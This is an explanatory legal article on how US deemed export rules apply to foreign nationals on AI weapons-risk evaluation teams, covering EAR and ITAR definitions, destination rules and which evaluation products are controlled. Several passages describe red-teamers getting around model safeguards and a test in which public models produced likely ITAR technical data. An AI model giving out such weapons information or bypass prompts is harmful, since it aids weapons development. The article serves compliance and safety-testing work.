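# Deemed Export Rules and Foreign Nationals on AI Weapons-Risk Evaluation Teams

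## What is a deemed export, and whom does the rule cover?

A deemed export is the release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law counts as an export to that person's country. For example, an American evaluator at an AI company in San Francisco might show a Canadian colleague the transcript of a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the transcript contains technical information that the United States controls, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, even though both people work in the same office.

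The rule applies in any American workplace that handles such information. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain what it means for AI companies. The three are lawyers who want the government to accommodate safety testing, and theirs is the fullest account of the law written with evaluators in mind.

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or a cyber weapon. In a biological evaluation, biosecurity experts and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) go through the stages of a weapons effort and check how much real help the model gives at each one. Some tests are short knowledge questions. Others are long multi-step tasks, extended conversations, or engineering exercises in which a harmless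 organism stands in for a dangerous one. The team also records how easily a user can get around the model's safeguards. The evaluation produces prompts, transcripts, scores and reports, and often proposals for fixing the safeguards.

Few people can do this work well, and many of them are not American. Companies employ foreign specialists directly and also bring in outside testers. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among these testers. To show how international the research field is, they cite a paper in *Science* on weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, written by researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions. This example does not show who sits on any one company's test team.

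### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items and information with both civilian and military uses. These include advanced AI chips, specialized radios, fracking equipment and some information about pathogens and toxins. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the department's U.S. Munitions List and the information that goes with them. Fighter jets and missiles are typical, but the list also includes biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

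DDTC's rules are stricter than BIS's because the two agencies have different purposes. BIS regulates ordinary commerce and lets much of it go to friendly countries without a license. DDTC regulates arms and requires companies to get authorization for almost any export of controlled information.

An item normally falls under either BIS's rules or the State Department's. BIS has no jurisdiction over items that State controls exclusively, but with few exceptions it has jurisdiction over the rest, as the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* rule on export definitions explains. A team that tests for nuclear risks also has to consider the Energy Department, which controls technology for producing special nuclear material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which controls reactor equipment.

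Under the EAR, the controlled information is "technology", which means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Under the ITAR, it is "technical data", which means information required for activities such as designing, developing, producing, operating, repairing or modifying a defense article. It is harder to determine which parts of an evaluation meet either definition.

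### Export and release

Both regulations count shipments and transmissions out of the United States as exports, along with certain transfers inside the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (15 CFR 734.13) includes releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The ITAR's *Export* section (22 CFR 120.50) uses almost identical wording, with "technical data" in place of "technology or source code".

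The key term is "release". Under the EAR (15 CFR 734.15), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's visual or other inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. The ITAR definition (22 CFR 120.56) has the same two routes for technical data. Neither definition requires intent to export. If the contents are controlled, showing a transcript to a foreign-person colleague is a release, and so is discussing the results at a whiteboard or posting them in the team's chat. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a page for the university's own researchers, also lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits.

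Under the ITAR, it is also a release to use "access information", such as a password, network code or decryption key, to let a foreign person see or possess unencrypted technical data. A company needs authorization to give a foreign colleague a password that could open the data, even if the colleague never uses it. The EAR provision is narrower and applies only when the person who passes on the password knows that an unauthorized release will result. Under both sets of rules, a foreign colleague's ability to reach an encrypted copy is not a release if the data are unclassified, end-to-end encrypted to the required standard, and not deliberately stored in certain listed countries.

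These definitions predate chatbots and are awkward to apply when the information comes from a model. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a Canadian researcher at an AI company who writes prompts to draw out controlled material. They think the interaction may be an export even though no American gives him the material. They add that if a publicly released model gave controlled biological information to foreign users, the developer or deployer could be responsible for a deemed export. Both points are their interpretation of the regulations.

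The EAR rule covers source code but not object code. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read, and object code is the compiled form that a machine runs. A foreign engineer on an evaluation team can therefore run a compiled program that BIS controls without a deemed export, as long as running it does not reveal controlled technology. Letting the engineer read the program's source code would be a deemed export. The ITAR has no matching exclusion. Its definition of technical data includes software directly related to defense articles and does not distinguish source code from object code.

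BIS explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the rule exists because there is no more effective way to disclose sensitive know-how than to work side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. A foreign engineer who learns a process in an Ohio plant can take that knowledge home, and controlling only shipments of blueprints would not prevent it. The rule is older than its present wording, which is from June 2016, when BIS and State rewrote their definitions together, partly to bring the two sets of rules closer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined release under the EAR to include a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment and facilities, whether or not the inspection revealed any technology. The 2016 definition is more lenient because it covers only inspections that do.

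### Who counts as a foreign person

Whether the rule covers someone depends on their immigration status. The eCFR's *Foreign person* entry defines a foreign person under the ITAR as any individual who is neither a lawful permanent resident nor a "protected individual" under a section of immigration law that shields certain workers from citizenship discrimination. Protected individuals include U.S. citizens, refugees and people with asylum. BIS uses the same test under the EAR, but warns that anyone claiming protected status must meet all the conditions in the statute.

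A Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore a U.S. person under these rules, and so is an Iranian with asylum. An American colleague can show either of them the transcript without making a deemed export. A British biologist on a temporary visa, such as an H-1B (for specialized occupations) or an O-1 (for people of extraordinary ability), is a foreign person, however long she has worked in the country. Her visa lets her hold the job but gives her neither permanent residence nor protected status, one of which a noncitizen needs to be a U.S. person. A pending green card application isn't enough either, because the exception in BIS's guidance is for people who have already received permanent residence.

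BIS says explicitly that it does not regulate hiring. A company may employ anyone who is authorized to work, and the rule restricts only what the company then shares with that employee.

Organizations can also be U.S. or foreign persons. Under the ITAR, a company incorporated in the United States is a U.S. person even if half its staff are not. Sending technical data to an American testing contractor is therefore not in itself an export, but an export occurs when an employee of the contractor who is a foreign person reads the data. Foreign governments and their agencies are foreign persons, and sending controlled results from a lab to the AI Security Institute in London is an ordinary export.

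A foreign person's employer can also affect whether a release needs a license. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and its FAQs discuss an Indian national on sabbatical from a listed organization who joins an American firm's training program. Because he still works for the listed organization, BIS treats a release to him as a release to his employer, and the firm needs a license even for technology it could otherwise share freely with Indians. If he had left the organization, the firm would need a license only for technology that requires one for India.

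### Which country the export goes to

Once a release to a foreign person has occurred, the law must assign it a destination, and the two sets of rules do this differently.

Under the EAR the destination is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". BIS gives the example of an Indian national with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. A release to him counts as a release to the United Kingdom, even after he comes to the United States, as long as he keeps that residency. If he becomes British, the destination is still the United Kingdom, even if he remains an Indian citizen. The test can also work against someone, since a Briton who later took Iranian citizenship would count as Iranian. Where a person's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country counts.

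Under the ITAR, a deemed export is treated as an export to every country in which the recipient "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Former citizenship therefore counts, but former permanent residency alone does not.

A researcher might be an Iranian citizen from birth who became British after moving to London and now works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Releasing EAR-controlled information to her counts as an export to the United Kingdom. Releasing ITAR-controlled information to her counts as an export to both the United Kingdom and Iran, even if she renounces her Iranian citizenship, because the ITAR counts every citizenship a person has held. State's policy is to deny defense exports to Iran, so her Iranian citizenship is the main obstacle to a license. One evaluation can produce material under both sets of rules, so her team may have to treat her as British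 for some documents and as both British and Iranian for others.

| Person working in the United States | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian citizen from birth, now also British | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and Iran |
| The same person after renouncing Iranian citizenship | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and Iran |
| Indian citizen with UK permanent residency | United Kingdom | India and United Kingdom |
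| Iranian citizen with a U.S. green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

Birthplace alone does not count under either test. The State Department once considered it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which described the change in February 2022 as part of a gradual shift toward considering a person's current ties.

In a proposed rule that month, the State Department (2022) sought to go further, writing that its experience since 2016 had changed its view that counting former citizenship was necessary. The change would help the researcher in the example only if she had given up her Iranian citizenship. It was still on the department's agenda in September 2025, according to Stagg's *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (2025), and the old wording was still in the copy of the ITAR that Lexaris, an online collection of legal texts, stored on 9 September 2026.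 The department then finished a 90-day overhaul of the ITAR on 28 October 2026, with twelve regulatory actions, eight of them already published, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. So anyone with a former citizenship should check the current text of section 120.50 before relying on the right-hand column.

Under the EAR, a company needs a BIS license for a deemed export only if sending the same technology to the foreign person's country would require one and no license exception is available. Much of the biological technology under the EAR can go to Canada without a license, so the company often won't need one for the Canadian in San Francisco. If the transcript contains ITAR technical data on biological agents, the company needs DDTC's authorization before he reads it.

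## Which parts of a hazard evaluation are controlled?

Whether the Canadian evaluator may read the transcript depends on what the transcript contains. Most of what a hazard evaluation produces is probably not controlled. The most likely exceptions are the grading rubric, which contains the right answers, and the raw transcripts, which nobody can classify with confidence before reading them.

The EAR and the ITAR each list items, such as toxins or missiles, and control information based on its connection to a listed item. To classify a document, a lawyer identifies the listed item that the information concerns, then asks whether someone would need the information to make or use that item. Both sets of rules mostly exclude information that is already public, but their conditions for excluding it differ.

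### Biology and chemistry

Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code in which a letter marks the kind of item: C for materials, D for software and E for technology (eCFR, *The Commerce Control List*, current to 12 August 2026). Entry 1C351 covers "human and animal pathogens" and toxins. Entry 1C350 covers "chemicals that may be used as precursors for toxic chemical agents", many of which also have ordinary industrial uses.

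Both entries cover physical material. A pathogen is covered only as an isolated live culture, and a toxin only as an isolated or extracted preparation. An evaluation done on a computer involves neither, so only the technology entries matter.

| EAR entry | Technology it covers |
|---|---|
| 1E001 | "Development" or "production" of listed materials, including those in 1C350 and 1C351 |
| 1E350 | Facilities "designed or intended to produce chemicals controlled by 1C350" |
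| 1E351 | "Disposal of chemicals or microbiological materials" in 1C350, 1C351 and two related entries |
| 1E355 | Production of certain toxic chemicals on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The most important entry for evaluators is 1E001, which is easy to miss when working from summaries. For example, *Controlled Items*, a page for researchers at Oregon Health & Science University, gives 1E351 as the technology entry for pathogens, although that entry covers only disposal.

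BIS controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, according to the rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. The EAR defines "required" narrowly, as the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled characteristics. A transcript therefore does not fall under 1E001 merely because it mentions a listed pathogen. Production steps specific to a listed organism would probably qualify, but advice on sterilizing glassware would not, because it applies equally to harmless bacteria.

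1E001 is also narrower than the general rule because it covers development and production but not use. It could cover a passage on growing a listed pathogen, but it would not cover one on using the finished agent. That second passage might still raise a question under the ITAR.

Evaluators often substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one, and information about a harmless organism normally falls outside 1E001. A weakened strain of a listed pathogen still counts as a listed pathogen, however, because entry 1C351 applies "regardless of quantity or attenuation". The entry includes weakened strains that the federal health and agriculture departments exempt from their own lists of dangerous agents, but it does not cover vaccines.

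Other countries have similar controls because governments set most of these entries jointly. The Federal Register (2023) attributes the controls in 1C351, 1E001 and 1E351, apart from one subgroup of pathogens, to the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 members that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items. The Dutch government applied such rules to written findings in 2012, when it required a license for information about genetically modified bird flu before *Science* could publish it, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a forum post by a lawyer interested in biosecurity.

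Category XIV of the ITAR's Munitions List covers agents adapted for war. OHSU describes the category in older wording, which includes agents modified "for the purpose of increasing their capability to produce casualties". The State Department has since rewritten the category around specified kinds of modification, so a compliance officer should use the current section 121.1 of the ITAR.

The same species can therefore fall under either agency. BIS controls the ordinary form of a listed pathogen, and State controls forms with the modifications in Category XIV, along with the technical data "directly related" to them. According to the eCFR text, Category XIV also covers technical data on certain equipment for detecting chemical and biological agents if the Defense Department paid to develop that equipment. Purely defensive work by evaluators with military funding can therefore fall under the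 ITAR.

### Nuclear

Four agencies share control over nuclear information. Category XVI of the ITAR's Munitions List covers articles related to nuclear weapons, chiefly tools that simulate nuclear detonations and their effects, and the technical data that go with them. BIS controls materials and technology that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Which agency has jurisdiction can depend on an item's purpose. BIS controls certain metal alloys, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of the same alloys when they are specially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes.

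The Energy Department controls much of the rest, under rules separate from the EAR and the ITAR. Its regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, covers unclassified nuclear technology and assistance to foreign nuclear programs. Part 810 has its own deemed export rule, so a lab may need the Energy Department's authorization before it shows such technology to a foreign colleague in the United States. According to a note in entry 1E001, technology for one kind of isotope separation falls under Part 810, not BIS.

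Restricted Data is a category of classified information under the Atomic Energy Act. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Americans also need a security clearance to see Restricted Data, so excluding foreign colleagues is not enough.

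The government has long held that such data are classified from the moment they exist, whoever produced them. The courts have never settled whether this applies to private people who work the data out for themselves. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The courts also haven't settled whether the doctrine would apply to text from a privately owned AI model. A company that tests for nuclear risks without the government's involvement therefore faces a legal question that it cannot resolve by choosing which employees to assign.

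### Cyber

The main cyber entries depend on the term "intrusion software". BIS defines this roughly as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats protective measures on a device in order to take or change data, or to run instructions supplied from outside. Entry 4D004 covers tools specially designed or adapted for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of such software. Entry 4E001 covers, among other things, the technology, or know-how, for developing it.

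In a typical cyber evaluation, the model must find a flaw in a computer system and write code that exploits it. A transcript that explains how the exploit works may contain technology controlled under 4E001. A program the team built to generate exploits automatically might be software controlled under 4D004. A general-purpose testing program probably would not be, because it isn't specially designed for that use.

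Under a note to 4E001, its controls on this technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'". BIS defines both terms to cover exchanges with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. If a model finds a real flaw in widely used software, the team can describe it to the software's foreign maintainers without triggering 4E001.

The carve-out for disclosure helps less with the evaluation itself. Many tests use practice targets with deliberate flaws, so there is no flaw to report and no one to fix it. Showing the transcript to a foreign colleague for grading does not fit the definition of disclosure well. The note that creates the carve-out also does not apply to 4D004, which exempts only certain software updates that a system's owner has authorized. A second note preserves the authorities' right to check whether a company has complied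 with 4E001, so a team that relies on the carve-out should record whom it told and why. Some software for military or intelligence purposes falls under the ITAR instead, in Category XI of the Munitions List.

### Information that no entry covers

Information that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the Commerce Control List is designated EAR99. A company can usually share it with a foreign colleague without a license.

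The main exception is the "catch-all" rule, which CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* explains. A company needs a license even for an unlisted item if it knows that someone will use the item to develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" of such use, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out may count as knowing. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* describes how the same combination of lists and end-use rules applies to AI. Evaluations are meant to prevent weapons, so the rule should seldom affect colleagues working in good faith, but it would matter if a company ignored signs that an outside tester had another purpose.

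Another EAR rule restricts what U.S. persons do, wherever they are. They need authorization to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an American on a safety team who gets a model to describe steps toward modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They think this should not violate the rule, because testing a system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. But BIS had not confirmed that reading when they wrote, and they worry that the uncertainty could discourage legitimate testing.

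### One evaluation, product by product

Suppose an AI company tests a new model's knowledge of a pathogen listed in 1C351. American and Canadian specialists write the questions and a grading rubric, run the model, score its answers and recommend changes to its safeguards. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, neither BIS nor DDTC had yet issued authoritative guidance on AI model outputs. The judgments in the table therefore come from applying the legal definitions, and an agency could reach different ones.

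| Product | Likely to be controlled? | How sure can one be? |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Mostly no; detailed task prompts may be | Fairly sure for short questions, less for long ones |
| Grading rubric | Often, if it contains unpublished production details | Fairly sure after expert review |
| Raw transcript | Sometimes | Unsure until an expert has read it |
| Refusal | No | Very sure, if the log contains nothing else |
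| Aggregate score | No | Very sure |
| Report on safeguards | Only if it includes controlled examples | Fairly sure once someone has checked the examples |

**Question set.** A short question usually contains little that would help anyone produce a pathogen. A long task prompt can contain much more, because its author may have to describe several correct steps before asking for the next one. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, though unmarked. Bloomfield and colleagues think the EAR may cover prompts designed to elicit a toxin's production method, and the ITAR may cover testing protocols that reveal how to turn an agent into a weapon.

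**Grading rubric.** The rubric can be more sensitive than anything the model writes because experts have written and checked it, and it has to be specific enough to separate a useful answer from a vague one. If it describes unpublished production steps for the listed pathogen, it probably contains technology under 1E001. A rubric that only awards points for naming well-known textbook facts probably does not. The author's nationality doesn't change the classification. If the Canadian specialist writes the rubric from his own knowledge, the company has arguably released nothing to him, but showing it to a British colleague may still be a deemed export.

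**Raw transcript.** A transcript may contain anything from a textbook summary to a detailed, original method. Its classification depends on its most sensitive part, so one paragraph can determine the classification of a log hundreds of pages long. That paragraph does not make the other pages controlled, so a team can in principle remove it and share the rest. Finding it is difficult because the reader needs enough expertise to recognize sensitive material.

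A plain refusal contains no technical information, but evaluators often keep the reasoning that some models write before the final answer. That reasoning may include details the refusal omits. A refusal may also follow several helpful answers in the same conversation. The team should therefore classify the whole log, not just the last message.

An aggregate score, such as 62% of questions answered correctly, is neither technology nor technical data because it would not help anyone produce a pathogen. The same is true of a comparison with an earlier model or with human experts. A breakdown that reproduces the questions and shows which answers were right is different, because it amounts to a partial copy of the rubric.

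**Report on safeguards.** A finding that users can get around a filter by rephrasing a request is not information about producing a pathogen. It probably isn't technology for intrusion software either, since an ordinary prompt is not software that defeats a computer's protections. The risk comes from the examples, because a report often quotes successful prompts and the answers that followed. Engineers may need many such examples to train a better filter, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that improving safeguards may itself involve controlled transfers. A foreign engineer could usually read the report's conclusions but might need a license to see its examples.

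Evaluations for other weapons follow a similar pattern. In a cyber evaluation, the most sensitive document is often the reference solution, which contains a working exploit. In a nuclear evaluation, even Americans may need a clearance to see the rubric.

### Text that a model writes

The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is needed for, not on who or what produced it. As Just Security argues, a schematic for a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document, and the law treats the two alike. This control on the text is separate from any control on the model itself.

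A model trained on public text can produce information that is not public. Much of what models write repeats public sources, but a model can also combine scattered facts into organized guidance that appears in none of those sources, or go beyond them. Hazard evaluations test for this ability because a model that only repeated public sources would add little to the danger.

The Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, tested whether models already produce controlled information. Two of Bloomfield's co-authors work there, Schnabel as its president, so the most detailed legal analysis and the only reported test come largely from the same people. The Institute worked with an ITAR expert who used to assess for DDTC whether items fell under the ITAR. They questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced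 information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

The result is a proof of concept. The questions were straightforward and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. The Institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, because it did not want to give others a guide to evading the ITAR. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether any of the categories concerned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Just Security does not report how many questions the team asked or how often a model produced such information, so readers cannot tell whether this happened rarely or every time.

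Nobody designed the items to check whether the information was correct. This matters legally as well as practically, because a method that does not work is hard to describe as "required" for making anything, although a partly correct method might contain steps that are. The finding rests on one expert's judgment of what would likely qualify, and DDTC has not ruled on the outputs. It does support the modest conclusion that a lab cannot assume a model's answers are free of ITAR data just because the model is sold to the public. That assumption is even weaker for hazard evaluations, which often use versions with fewer safeguards.

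### Who is the exporter?

When a model generates the information, it is not obvious who is responsible for getting authorization. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR does not define "exporter", but its rules are written as if the exporter controls the transfer.

Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed the model, operates it and gave the user access. The foreign user receives the information, so he cannot be its exporter. The company has some control, though imperfect, because it decides whom to admit and which safeguards to apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not prove fault, and the company is not automatically excused if a user tricks the model. The argument covers models that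 a company keeps on its own servers, but not models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control who runs them.

If a Canadian chemist works out a method on an American company's computer, the company has not disclosed the method to him. One could reasonably argue that the same is true of a Canadian evaluator who draws new information out of a model with his own expert questions. The comparison is weaker when the model supplies most of the substance, which is the situation an evaluation is meant to detect. Until an agency or court decides the point, a cautious company would treat its foreign evaluators' own conversations with the model as possible exports.

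In the hypothetical evaluation, the company is the clearest candidate for the exporter. If an American employee shows the transcript to the Canadian, the company has released it through its employee. If the Canadian prompts the model himself, the company gave him access and, by Just Security's reasoning, is still the exporter.

If an AI company gives an outside American testing firm access to its model and one of the firm's foreign employees uses it, both companies have some control over the release. The AI company operates the model, but the testing firm chose the employee and may be the only one of the two that knows the employee's nationality. The definitions do not make clear which company is responsible for the release. The companies can agree by contract on who will apply for a license and who will check nationalities, but their agreement does not determine who is liable to the government.

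### Why a lab cannot always classify an output in advance

Export rules developed around a known item that one party sends to another. A company can have a specialist classify a blueprint before emailing it, but the answer to an evaluation question does not exist until the model generates it, and the same question may produce a different answer the next time.

Answers to questions about the same subject can be classified differently. Suppose the evaluators ask about one listed pathogen in a long conversation. An early reply might repeat a published description, which is probably uncontrolled. A later one might give unpublished production details and fall under 1E001. If the conversation turns to changes that would make the pathogen more effective as a weapon, the next reply might contain ITAR technical data. The Canadian could often see the first two replies without a license, but the company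 would need DDTC's authorization before he saw the third, which may appear while he is at the keyboard.

Just Security estimates that classification typically takes an expert hours, because the expert must compare the technical details with the regulations. According to the article, current automated systems probably cannot do this reliably, since the answer depends on the technical content, the regulatory category, the recipient's nationality and whether the information is already public. It describes AI companies as having three bad options: classifying outputs in real time, which they cannot do reliably; blocking whole subjects, which would make the models much less useful; and releasing models without controls, which risks violations.

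An evaluation team knows who its testers are and can check their status before the test begins, whereas a company that serves the public may have anonymous users who lie about their location and nationality. But blocking sensitive subjects is an even worse option for the team than for the company, because the test is meant to find out what the model will produce on them.

The team can identify in advance the strictest rules that a set of questions could plausibly trigger. Questions about general laboratory skills might at worst produce EAR technology. Questions about turning an agent into a weapon could produce ITAR data, and questions about nuclear weapon design could produce Restricted Data. The cautious course is to treat each transcript as subject to the strictest rules identified until a qualified U.S. person, with a clearance if necessary, has read it. That reader may conclude that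 much of the material was already public.

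## Do the exclusions for public information and fundamental research apply?

The exclusions cover much of what an evaluation produces, but they are least likely to cover the passages that worry evaluators most. Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude information that is already public and some research intended for publication. A foreign colleague can therefore usually read a transcript that repeats a textbook. If the transcript goes beyond public sources and the company keeps it confidential, the exclusions probably will not apply.

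### What the EAR excludes

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is "published", and so outside the EAR, once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Subscriptions that anyone may buy, open libraries, open conferences and public websites qualify. The rule also covers an unpublished manuscript or dataset that its author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted for publication. Because the rule covers only unclassified technology, it does not exclude any Restricted Data that a nuclear team's transcripts may contain.

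A separate rule covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". According to BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology that comes out of such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so without restriction. In an older FAQ, BIS adds that the research qualifies whether or not a journal accepts the results.

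The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled information used to conduct it. If an AI company gives a research group a grading rubric with unpublished production details, showing the rubric to a foreign member of the group can still be a deemed export, even if the exclusion covers the group's own findings.

### Where the ITAR is narrower

The ITAR excludes two relevant kinds of information from its definition of technical data (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*): general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", and information in the public domain. Information enters the public domain only in the ways listed in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, a reprint of the ITAR text as of February 2026. These include bookstores, open subscriptions, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United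 States. The list does not mention the internet, and any other public release counts only after the responsible government agency has approved it.

| Situation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a public library | Excluded | Excluded |
| Text found only on an open website | Excluded | Not listed; release needs government approval |
| Paper handed out at an open conference abroad | Excluded | Not listed; the conference must be in the United States |
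| Draft sent to a foreign co-author for publication | Excluded | Not listed |
| Company research meant for publication | Can qualify as fundamental research | Cannot qualify as fundamental research |

Some universities read the ITAR list less strictly. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites that the public can reach without access controls, though this summary does not bind the State Department. The difference matters mainly for material that may exist only online, such as a forum post or leaked manual that a model may have learned from, because most science on the web is also in libraries.

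The EAR and ITAR also differ on the effect of publication. A company that posts its own EAR-controlled technology on an open website takes it out of the EAR, though no responsible team would publish a dangerous rubric to avoid applying for a license. Posting ITAR technical data without approval does not put it in the public domain.

### The case that most material is exempt

Developers train models largely on public text, so much of what a model writes repeats information that anyone can already find. The exclusions depend on whether the information is public, regardless of who or what conveys it. If a journal has published a method for growing a listed pathogen, the EAR treats the method the same way whether a foreign evaluator reads it in the journal, hears it from an American colleague or sees it in the model's output. This point is settled because it follows directly from the regulation.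 The ITAR also treats the three cases alike if the source is on the State Department's list.

The ITAR also excludes commonly taught principles, even when nobody can identify the book they came from. Under the EAR, advice that applies equally to harmless organisms usually falls outside the narrow definition of "required" technology, even if no exclusion applies. A multiple-choice test of general microbiology, or a transcript in which the model explains how vaccines work, should therefore raise no export question for a foreign evaluator.

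It is difficult to prove that the information in a particular passage is already published. A reviewer has to find a publication that contains it, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. If a model paraphrases an article accurately but adds a detail, the reviewer needs a separate source for that detail. The Canadian evaluator's company can make this easier by asking reviewers to record the source they found for each sensitive passage, but the work still requires an expert and is slowest for the most specialized material.

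### When a model combines public facts

A Just Security article argues that when a model organizes scattered public facts into guidance that no source contains, the result may be new controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, though much of both articles comes from the Law Reform Institute. Neither regulation mentions compilations of public facts, so this remains the commentators' interpretation.

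Whether a model's guidance counts as public depends mainly on whether a lawyer considers each fact separately or the guidance as a whole. On the first approach, controlling guidance made up of public facts would be futile, because a foreign colleague could have looked up everything in it. On the second, what helps a person make something is often the choice between conflicting sources, the order of the steps and the correction of mistakes, and the guidance is not public if nobody has published those. The first approach is more convincing when a model only collects references, and the second when it fills a gap that the sources leave open. Most worrying transcripts probably fall between these two cases.

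To support its claim that models do more than repeat information, Just Security quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said they work as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Test results are better evidence. In 2025 the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, its 322 questions are meant to have answers that can't be found online. A forum post about the test, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%.

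By 2025 a public model was answering questions that specialists could not answer by searching. Those answers are not necessarily controlled, because much troubleshooting advice applies equally to harmless viruses, and an answer may be in an obscure paper that the specialists missed. But a company cannot assume that every correct answer has a public source.

A company can rely least on the public information exclusion for the results that most need discussion with foreign specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "uplift studies", which compare people who use a model with people who have, for example, only internet access. If the model's users do no better, its answers probably contained little that was not already public. If they do much better, the model may have supplied something that public sources lack, and the exclusion becomes doubtful. Uplift alone doesn't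 settle the question, because a model can also help by saving time or explaining published work clearly.

### Replies to a single user

According to Just Security, a model's answer is not public merely because anyone can ask for it. Both regulations require broad availability, and a model writes each reply for one person. Just Security cites no agency or court decision on this point, but its reading is close to the regulations' wording.

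The best counterargument is that selling access to a public chatbot is much like selling a subscription, and both regulations accept subscriptions that are open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. However, a model gives different users different text, unlike a magazine. The comparison is weaker still for hazard evaluations, which often use unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards that the public cannot access.

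### Results that a company keeps private

Confidential results are the easiest of the disputed cases to resolve. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally do not qualify for either exclusion, and the text of the regulations directly supports them. Under a note in BIS's rule on fundamental research, once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep technology restricted or proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR if it is of a kind that the EAR covers.

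When a company decides not to publish new technical information, it loses the protection of the exclusions for that information. Confidentiality does not make harmless information controlled, however. A secret test score is still not technology, and a textbook passage still counts as published when a company copies it into a confidential report.

The EAR's definition does not limit fundamental research to universities, as the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for the university's research administrators, also explains. An AI company that planned to publish an entire evaluation, and left its researchers free to do so, could claim the exclusion under the EAR. In practice, companies publish a summary and withhold the prompts, answers and rubrics that could help someone build a weapon. The published summary is free of export controls, but it probably would have been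 without the exclusion.

A result can also lose the fundamental research exclusion partway through an evaluation. Suppose a team of US and foreign nationals intends to publish an evaluation in full, but halfway through, the model produces a dangerous method and the team sensibly decides to withhold it. Because of that decision, the method no longer qualifies as fundamental research and becomes subject to the EAR, so the company may need a license before another foreign colleague sees it.

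### Why a university may share what a company may not

An American university lab could run the same test and share the results with its foreign students, because universities ordinarily publish their research, which fits the EAR's definition of fundamental research. The ITAR distinguishes more sharply between universities and companies. Only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States can use its fundamental-research exclusion, so an AI company cannot qualify even if it publishes everything.

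The university can lose the fundamental research exclusion by signing a contract that restricts publication. If an AI company pays the lab to test an unreleased model and requires its approval before the lab publishes anything, the researchers are not free to publish, so the results are not fundamental research under either the EAR or the ITAR. The EAR allows a few milder conditions. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, or check that the paper does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. The ITAR has no matching list, so a clause that is safe under the EAR could still disqualify research on weapons agents.

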